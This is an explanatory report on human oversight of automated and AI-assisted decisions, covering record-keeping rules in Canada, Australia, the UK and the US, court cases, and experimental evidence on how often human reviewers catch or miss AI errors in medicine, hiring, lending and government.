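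The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias, but it didn't recommend that a person make every decision.

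The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle, but has legislated for only some of them. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal in October 2024, and the same law restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the system of administrative decisions and appeals. A privacy amendment that takes effect on 10 December 2026 requires agencies and many businesses to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use computer programs. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), considers the amendment less strict than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the amendment, the woman would learn that software was involved, but she wouldn't be entitled to have a person look at her payslips.

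Australia has been slower to develop a general framework for automated decisions by government agencies. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. Neither the tribunal law nor the privacy amendment sets common rules on when an agency may automate a decision or what human review it must offer.

### The case against requiring an official

The most obvious objection to mandatory human decisions is delay. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each of Canada's 300,000 annual recalculations, the work would take 100,000 hours a year and require about 60 full-time staff. During the pandemic, it would have required more than 300 staff. Delays, like wrong decisions, harm claimants who are owed money, and officers who review files with no change have less time for the ones that matter.

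Human decisions are also inconsistent. In a 2007 study of American asylum cases, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted 88% of claims by Colombians, while another in the same court granted 5%. Differences between their cases might explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Software would at least apply the same rule each time.

Consistency is only worth having if the rule is right, though. Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a careless officer can harm only the people in their own caseload. A uniform error is also harder for a government to notice, because it doesn't produce the large gaps between offices that suggest one of them is doing something wrong.

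In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the affected person's interest, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden on the government. It held that the government could stop someone's disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because written medical evidence made mistakes less likely. The same reasoning suggests that an official's signature is a poor safeguard if the official only sees what the software saw, and that officials should be more involved where a conversation would bring out new facts, such as why a claimant missed an appointment.

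Governments can reduce the delay by automating only some decisions. They can automate approvals and send refusals to an officer, as Canada does with social insurance numbers. They can also have people make the decisions that need discretion, which is close to the German rule. A chapter in a book edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024) draws both distinctions, between favourable and unfavourable decisions and between discretionary and non-discretionary ones. If a government combined the two approaches, software would grant a standard payment to someone who plainly qualifies, and an officer would decide whether a claimant had "good reason" for a late form.

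A system can harm people without formally refusing them anything. It might close a recalculation file, which has the same effect as a refusal on someone who was owed a higher benefit, or put an application at the back of a two-year queue during triage. A department that automates only "favourable" decisions should therefore check a sample of the files that the software closed or postponed.

A more serious objection is that requiring a human decision can shield a government from criticism. *When Is a Decision Automated?* points out that governments defend controversial tools by saying that the tool doesn't make the final decision, as the UK did with a visa algorithm. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed systems in this way. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm assessed families' risk but didn't make the decisions.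 Thousands of families still fell into debt or poverty after false accusations, and the state placed more than a thousand children in care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Officials did make the decisions in the Dutch case, which would have formally satisfied the Canadian rule for Levels III and IV. The draft Canadian amendment would also have required them to review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, and an official can't honestly confirm that an accusation is accurate without looking at the family's evidence.

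## What must public bodies record?

A public body that uses AI must keep a record of each decision so that the person affected, an ombudsman or a court can examine it later. In a growing number of countries, it must also tell the public that the system exists.

Suppose a man's disability payment stops. Software compared his claim with tax data, found $9,000 in earnings that he hadn't declared, and recommended suspending the payment. The law lets an official suspend it if "satisfied" that he is no longer entitled to it, and an official approved the recommendation at 11:32. The $9,000 was back pay for work he did before he fell ill. His former employer had confirmed this in a letter that was already in his file. He wants to know whether the official considered the letter.

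### What Canada requires for each decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would cover this system, even though an official made the decision. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to document their systems' decisions and make the data those systems use and generate traceable, so someone should be able to trace the $9,000 to the tax record it came from. Departments must also keep every released version of the proprietary software they use and retain the right to test it for an audit or court case. An expert could then run the man's data through the version that flagged him, which the rules for lenders and hospitals rarely make possible.

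The directive also requires explanations. For systems at the lowest impact level, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must send a meaningful explanation with every decision that denies a benefit. The explanation has to cover the system's role, the data, the criteria it applied, its output and the main factors behind the decision. That would help the man spot the mistake about his back pay, but the department wouldn't have to tell him what the official did at 11:32.

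The Algorithmic Impact Assessment comes closer. In its spring 2025 revision, the Government of Canada asks departments whether the audit trail captures every recommendation, identifies the exact version of the system behind each decision and names the authorised decision-maker, and whether they log overrides. A department that answers no to any of these only loses mitigation points. The assessment has no question about whether officials record their reasons for agreeing with the system, and in this case there was no override to log.

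The Government of Canada's consultation draft of the 2025 amendments to the directive has the same bias. It proposes that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. Override records don't help a person affected by a decision in which the official agreed with the system.

Canadian privacy regulations generally require departments to keep personal information for at least two years after they last use it to make a decision about someone. This is four times the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs. However, a claimant who learns of an error in the third year may find that the department has already deleted the information.

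### The Ombudsman's audit trail

In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, updated the *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) with the information commissioner and the Attorney-General's Department. According to the guide, a system should automatically generate an audit trail as it works through a case. The trail should start with the legal authority for the decision and show who holds that authority. It should then identify each key decision point and link it to the relevant law or policy.

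The guide's checklist also asks whether the trail shows:

- who created the record, and when;
- who changed it, when, and what they changed;
- who viewed it, where privacy or commercial confidentiality is at stake;
- who made the final decision, and when.

Users must not be able to alter the audit trail, because it is evidence, but they may edit the statement of reasons that goes to the claimant to make it easier to understand. The statement should set out the findings of fact, how the agency weighed the evidence and why it preferred this decision to the alternatives, so a printout of the result isn't enough.

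The most valuable item on the checklist concerns discretion. It covers whether the system requires decision-makers to record their reasoning on matters of judgement, and whether that reasoning can be included in the statement of reasons. The Ombudsman's guide treats a requirement that an official be satisfied of something as a form of discretion. The official in the suspension case would therefore have to record why they found the tax figure convincing. They could still enter only "agree", but a reviewer would at least see that entry.

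None of this is mandatory. The guide's original version dates from 2007, and the trail it describes comes from business rules that a non-specialist can read. That works for a rule such as "flag undeclared earnings above $5,000", but much less well for a machine-learning model that gives the man a fraud risk of 0.83, because there is no rule to link to the law. For such a model, the agency would have to log the same details that a lender needs to explain a credit score.

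Even the entry for who made the decision can mislead. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, says that a law authorising automated decisions must name, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility. Under social security law, that person is the department's secretary. This establishes who is accountable for the decision, but the audit trail may name a secretary who has never heard of the claimant. The trail needs a separate entry showing who, if anyone, opened the case.

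### When a prompt is a public record

Freedom-of-information laws generally cover the recorded information that a public body holds, whatever software produced it. The US Federal Records Act likewise defines records "regardless of form or characteristics". If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a person's file instead of reading it, the prompt and the summary can therefore be covered. American brokers can argue that a prompt isn't a business communication, but public officials have much less room to argue this. In March 2025 the UK's technology department released ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, after *New Scientist* requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

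A freedom-of-information request covers only records that still exist. If the chatbot deletes conversations after 30 days and the man asks on day 45, the department can truthfully reply that it holds nothing. Archives and records laws determine what the department should have kept, and they usually let officials discard rough drafts and routine working papers. A summary that an official read alongside the file might qualify as a working paper. But if the official read only the summary, it was the evidence for the decision and belongs in the file, particularly if it left out the employer's letter.

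Departments can also withhold material that would reveal how they detect fraud. The man may do better by requesting his own personal data, although similar exemptions can apply.

### Registers of systems

A claimant can't ask for the log of a system he has never heard of. Governments have tried to solve this by publishing lists of their systems, and the lists differ a great deal in what they ask about people:

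| Public record | Count | What it asks about human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessments | 18 in April 2024 | Decision-maker's identity, override logs, training on automation bias, recourse |
| Canada's AI register | 409 systems in November 2025 | No specific field |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 125 records in April 2026 | What people decide and review, their training, appeals |
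| US use-case inventories | 3,611 uses for 2025 | For deployed high-impact uses: operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process |

Canadian departments must publish an impact assessment before they launch a system, but the directive covers only administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* that only 4% of 303 automated government tools, about a dozen, had a published assessment. The public could therefore examine very few of the tools this way, though 4% isn't a compliance rate because many of the others may not have needed an assessment.

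The AI register covers more systems in less detail. The Government of Canada calls it an early version and compiled it from existing sources, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. Das and colleagues analysed every entry and found that the entries describe what the tools do and how much work they save, but include little about officials' discretion or training. For example, the register barely mentions how officers review flags from Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that ranks and flags travellers using 28 banks of personal information. It also doesn't list Chinook, a tool for processing visa applications, at least under that name.

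A second version is due by the end of 2026, and the draft was on schedule in June, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The plan promises information on data, training, quality assurance and accountability. A field for who reviews the output would be easy to add.

The UK standard has the best questions for public bodies to answer. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes its two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and detailed information for experts. The second tier includes a field on human decisions and review. Departments were slow to use the standard and had published only 33 records by January 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool it had identified in departments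 as of March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, although they too must publish records. Councils and police forces take part voluntarily.

The American inventories are the largest, partly because they include items that the British records don't. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the listed uses. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, mostly because the agency added research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

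The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) limits its risk management questions to deployed, high-impact uses. Most are multiple choice, and none covers whether a person reviews each decision. An agency could therefore answer every question favourably about a system that suspends benefits by itself.

Agencies also decide which uses count as high-impact. They put 12% of uses in that category, and listed another 110 that they had presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies ruled uses out because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency can therefore exclude a system because an official is involved, and then leave out the information on how well that official is trained, which is reported for high-impact uses. Some agencies omitted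 the ID numbers that let researchers follow a system from year to year.

Australia relies on each agency to publish its own AI transparency statement. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) says many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative a year after they became mandatory. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner asks agencies to go further and list the decisions they automate, with examples.

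### What courts do with a thin record

A judge who reviews an official decision usually looks at the reasons and evidence behind it. If the authority can't produce them, the judge may set the decision aside and order a new one.

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and in 2011 many of their budgets fell. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts because the notices hadn't properly told people why their budgets were lower. The following year, the trial judge held that the budget tool itself violated the constitutional right to due process, because the state had built it on unreliable data and participants had no fair way to challenge the result.

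In Houston, a school district rated teachers with scores from a private company's secret software, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The district couldn't recalculate a score to check it. In 2017 a federal judge found that teachers had "no meaningful way" to ensure that their scores were correct, and let their due process claim go to trial. The district settled before a final judgment.

Claimants have a harder time when an official has signed plausible reasons. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man whom Canada had refused a work permit objected to the use of the immigration department's Chinook software in his case. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and said it would judge whether the decision was reasonable regardless of any use of AI. The department says Chinook contains no AI. The court's approach is defensible, since who drafted a decision doesn't change whether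 it is reasonable. But it gives departments more reason to produce good explanations than to make sure an official has thought about the case.

### What the man on disability benefit can see

He can start with the register entry, if there is one. It can't mention his case, but if it follows the British model, it might say that an official checks the whole file before suspending a payment. He can then hold the department to that.

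He learns about the $9,000 from the decision letter. Software could have written the decision letter, so it isn't evidence that anyone considered his employer's letter. The audit trail adds the recommendation, the official's name and the approval at 11:32. If it also logs who viewed each document, he can find out whether the official opened the employer's letter. If no viewing was logged, that would be strong evidence that the official didn't read it, unless a copy or summary was available elsewhere. A viewing logged at 11:31 would prove that the letter was on the screen a minute before the approval, but not that the official read it.

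Only the official's own recorded reasoning could show the person affected that the official considered his case. Suppose it reads: "Employer says this is back pay, but there is no payslip to confirm the dates." The person then knows that the official read the employer's letter, and that he needs to find the payslip. If it reads "agree with system", he learns nothing about what the official considered, but his lawyer can ask how those three words show that the official was satisfied.

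## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but they miss many and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Most oversight rules rest on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority will notice a bad output. Researchers have tested this by measuring how often people reject wrong advice, how often the final decision is right, and whether reviewers remove discrimination or add to it.

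A reviewer can catch many of a model's errors and still make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a credit model gets 900 of 1,000 applications right. An employee corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes but also overturns 60 correct decisions, so the bank now gets 880 applications right instead of 900.

### A person and an AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared the overall performance of people working with AI against that of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium), though it did better than people working alone by 0.64.

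The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Approving or refusing a loan is such a task. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but that could have been due to chance.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when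 to trust themselves.

This complicates oversight rules, because an organisation often buys a system because it outperforms the staff. But the experiments usually give the person and the AI the same information, whereas a loan officer may have evidence the model lacks.

Newer models haven't changed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results where experimenters also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and found effects in the same direction.

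Trials with doctors fit the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which 50 American doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close that gap with a version of GPT-4 that showed where its opinion and the doctor's agreed and differed. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than either group. A better design can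 therefore bring doctors roughly level with the AI, though this one did not help them outperform it.

*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes the opposite, that AI with a person in the loop outperforms either AI or clinicians working alone. It is a narrative review that included theoretical papers and didn't pool results, so it carries much less weight than the meta-analyses.

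### When the AI is wrong

Averages like these can hide how people respond to a bad output. Experimenters therefore plant errors and watch.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Another study that Sánchez reviews tracked the eyes of 10 NHS readers as they examined 60 mammograms, including some with cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

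Two other studies tested diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared clinicians' accuracy when decision-support software suggested the right diagnosis and when it suggested a wrong one.

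| Reviewers | Compared with | Score in the comparison | Score when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | Correct suggestions | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced radiologists | Correct suggestions | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| NHS readers, on cancers the AI missed | Reading without AI | 71% | 39% |
| Doctors in Pakistan | Error-free recommendations | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | Correct suggestions | 62.5% | 40.0% |

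The NHS readers' result is particularly worrying because the AI's error was only an omission. When it failed to mark cancers, the readers found far fewer of them than they did unaided. The drop in Pakistan looks milder, but those doctors received sound advice on half their cases, so the score probably understates the harm in the other half.

A hospital can't use the radiologists' figures to predict how many errors its own staff will miss. The experiment used a fake AI that was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. But rare errors aren't necessarily easier to catch, because a radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row has little reason to suspect the next one.

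Not all reviewers defer to the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10, while other studies reported clinicians dismissing alerts or distrusting the AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment, the participants were mostly nurses and accepted half the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI.

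An overseer may also need to notice that a system has started to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its advice was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and 0% of the last ten.

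The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. By the end, following the AI would have scored zero, so they did reject a lot of its bad advice, but they still did worse than people judging the same sounds without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that they had noticed the decline. Their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some of them seem to have blamed their own hearing.

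Checking an AI's sources can mislead a reviewer, even though it should protect them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They answered alone first, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and citations from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

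The experiment also shows that doctors often missed CORA's errors when a citation seemed to support them. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. But a language model can easily cite a real textbook page that doesn't quite support its answer, and the answer will probably influence how a busy reviewer reads the page.

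### What happens in working clinics

The best evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The software scored each examination for risk, sent those at low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those at high risk to two, and marked suspicious areas (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

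Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The extra detections might have been harmless growths, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading wasn't meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms were no more common with AI.

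MASAI tested the accuracy of a whole screening process. It had no group screened by AI alone and no planted errors, so it can't show how often the radiologists corrected the software. A hospital could cite it as a good reason to use AI with radiologists, but not as proof that its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients when they used AI that highlights suspicious tissue, compared with 40.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

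The study measures doctors' skill rather than whether they catch the AI's errors, and it is only a before-and-after comparison. The patients might have differed between the two periods, or doctors might have saved the AI for the more difficult cases. Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal. If it holds up, organisations have a serious problem, because the longer reviewers work with a good system, the less useful they may be when it fails.

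Sometimes a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot detect the machine's errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors must have known that many alerts were false, but they had no alert to question when the model missed a case.

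Results from real clinics can also be less alarming than those from experiments. In a 2026 randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did barely better than guessing when they tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is decent evidence that the doctors weren't copying its output, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake.

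### Fairness in hiring, lending and government

Human review is supposed to stop discrimination as well as mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game for money, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

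About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the fair AI showed no such preference and those who used the generic AI were biased against women. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. The AI Act's duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias seems a weak safeguard, since these overseers had received an explicit warning.

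The reviewers were not especially deferential to the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Discrimination still affected their decisions because they did not single out the discriminatory advice to ignore. A bank would therefore be mistaken to cite its many overrides as proof of fair lending.

In interviews, some participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

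Officials may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people used a prediction of teachers' performance to decide whose contract to end. Participants didn't follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed advice from either source more when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination.

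Field data from public bodies is scarcer and mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% performed better on both accuracy and fairness. A policy that treats all reviewers alike will therefore underuse the good ones or rely too much on the bad ones.

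*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more hopeful evidence. It examined a child welfare hotline where a software fault had caused the risk tool to miscalculate some scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. These workers were catching errors, and they could draw on the call and the family's records as well as the score.

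### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials have discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them.

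The second step in the argument is political. If a government can make a doubtful algorithm acceptable by adding a reviewer, it has less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the output. On this view, a bad safeguard is worse than none because it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have questioned. Toro-Tobon makes much the same argument about hospitals, complaining that review moves responsibility from developers to doctors.

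Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would publish the justification, and couldn't use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. Green would rule out an algorithm that violates basic rights or can't be trusted, even if a person oversaw it.

In the case of the man whose disability payment stopped because software misclassified back pay as undeclared earnings, Green's proposal would have required the department to show before launch that officials who see the software's recommendation notice an employer's letter. The department could have tested this on a few hundred old files. If most officials had missed the letter, the department couldn't have relied on their approval as a safeguard.

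One reply is that people are capable of effective review, but the experiments lack the conditions for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says an overseer needs four things: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own attention and behaviour, and intentions that suit the role. The hotline workers seem to have met these conditions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals knew only a few characteristics of each applicant, and their pay gave them no reason to care about fairness. This reply is reasonable, but it supports Green's argument as much as it answers the critique, because if effective oversight needs four conditions that many workplaces don't meet, a rule that simply requires a reviewer will often fail.

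Another reply is that Green sets the wrong standard, since officials made many bad decisions before algorithms arrived, and people with AI outperform people alone in both meta-analyses. That is a good argument for using AI, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer makes the AI safe, which is what the policies claim.

Review can also be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want a person to listen. Green's critique mostly doesn't affect this argument, because it concerns human judgment when the algorithm produces its result, not later appeals.

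Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal. It could delay harmless tools for months, and it makes little sense for a bank or a private hospital, which answers to a regulator, not to voters. Requiring evidence beforehand is easier to defend. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, made this narrower recommendation while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It said that human oversight should be tested, and not relied on if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Even an imperfect test would improve on most of the rules this report has covered, which require none.

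### Which conditions help

There is little evidence that giving reviewers more time helps them catch errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed the decline. Reviewers surely need some minimum time to examine a case, but more than that may not help if they have nothing else to check.

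Many designers recommend that reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but the results are disappointing. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants judged each heart sound first, and in the last ten cases they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, though doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When doctors answered first, the AI's opinion also seemed to copy from theirs, despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

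Independent review seems to work better if reviewers stay independent of the AI throughout their reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither had flagged it. This was found to be better than ordinary double reading. The two radiologists couldn't quietly defer to the software, because a disagreement had to go to other people.

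Explanations help when they give the reviewer something to check. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this was a correlation across very different experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify.

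Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A mark on a mammogram takes seconds to inspect, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. The idea is untested, though it fits the results well. For a refused loan, "no salary payment in March or April" is a better explanation than "irregular income", because the employee reviewing the refusal can check it against the bank statement.

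General training isn't enough, since wrong advice still lowered doctors' scores in the Pakistani trial even though all of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating its output critically. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A warning about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating with a red, amber or green light from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

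It isn't clear from that trial which of the two cues was responsible for the result. The light seems more promising, because an overall accuracy figure can backfire. In the heart-sound study, the researchers suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to trust the system after it had broken. But a light based on other language models will presumably stay green when all the models make the same mistake.

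Reviewers themselves ask for feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out right, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. None of the trials above tested feedback, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense. A radiologist who learns which dismissed flags turned out to be cancer can adjust, but a loan employee who never hears about the people they refused can't tell which refusals were mistakes. An organisation can provide some feedback by mixing in cases with known answers.

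Selective referral has the best support, because MASAI tested it on more than 100,000 women. The software selected which images a second radiologist should read, and the radiologists found more cancers while doing far less reading. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work instead of both doing all of it, although that too is only a correlation. In lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases, which are the ones a bank would want to refer.

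However, a bank should be careful about copying the Swedish design. In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every woman's images, even if the software rated her low-risk. If a bank sends only borderline scores to an employee, no human reviews the other cases.

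## How can records show that a review was real?

A log entry such as "approved by J. Smith, 14:02" shows only that somebody used Smith's account to approve a case at that time. A better log can also record, for each case, what Smith looked at, whether Smith formed an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation, and whether Smith was allowed to disagree with it. To learn whether Smith usually catches mistakes, the organisation has to test Smith on cases with known answers.

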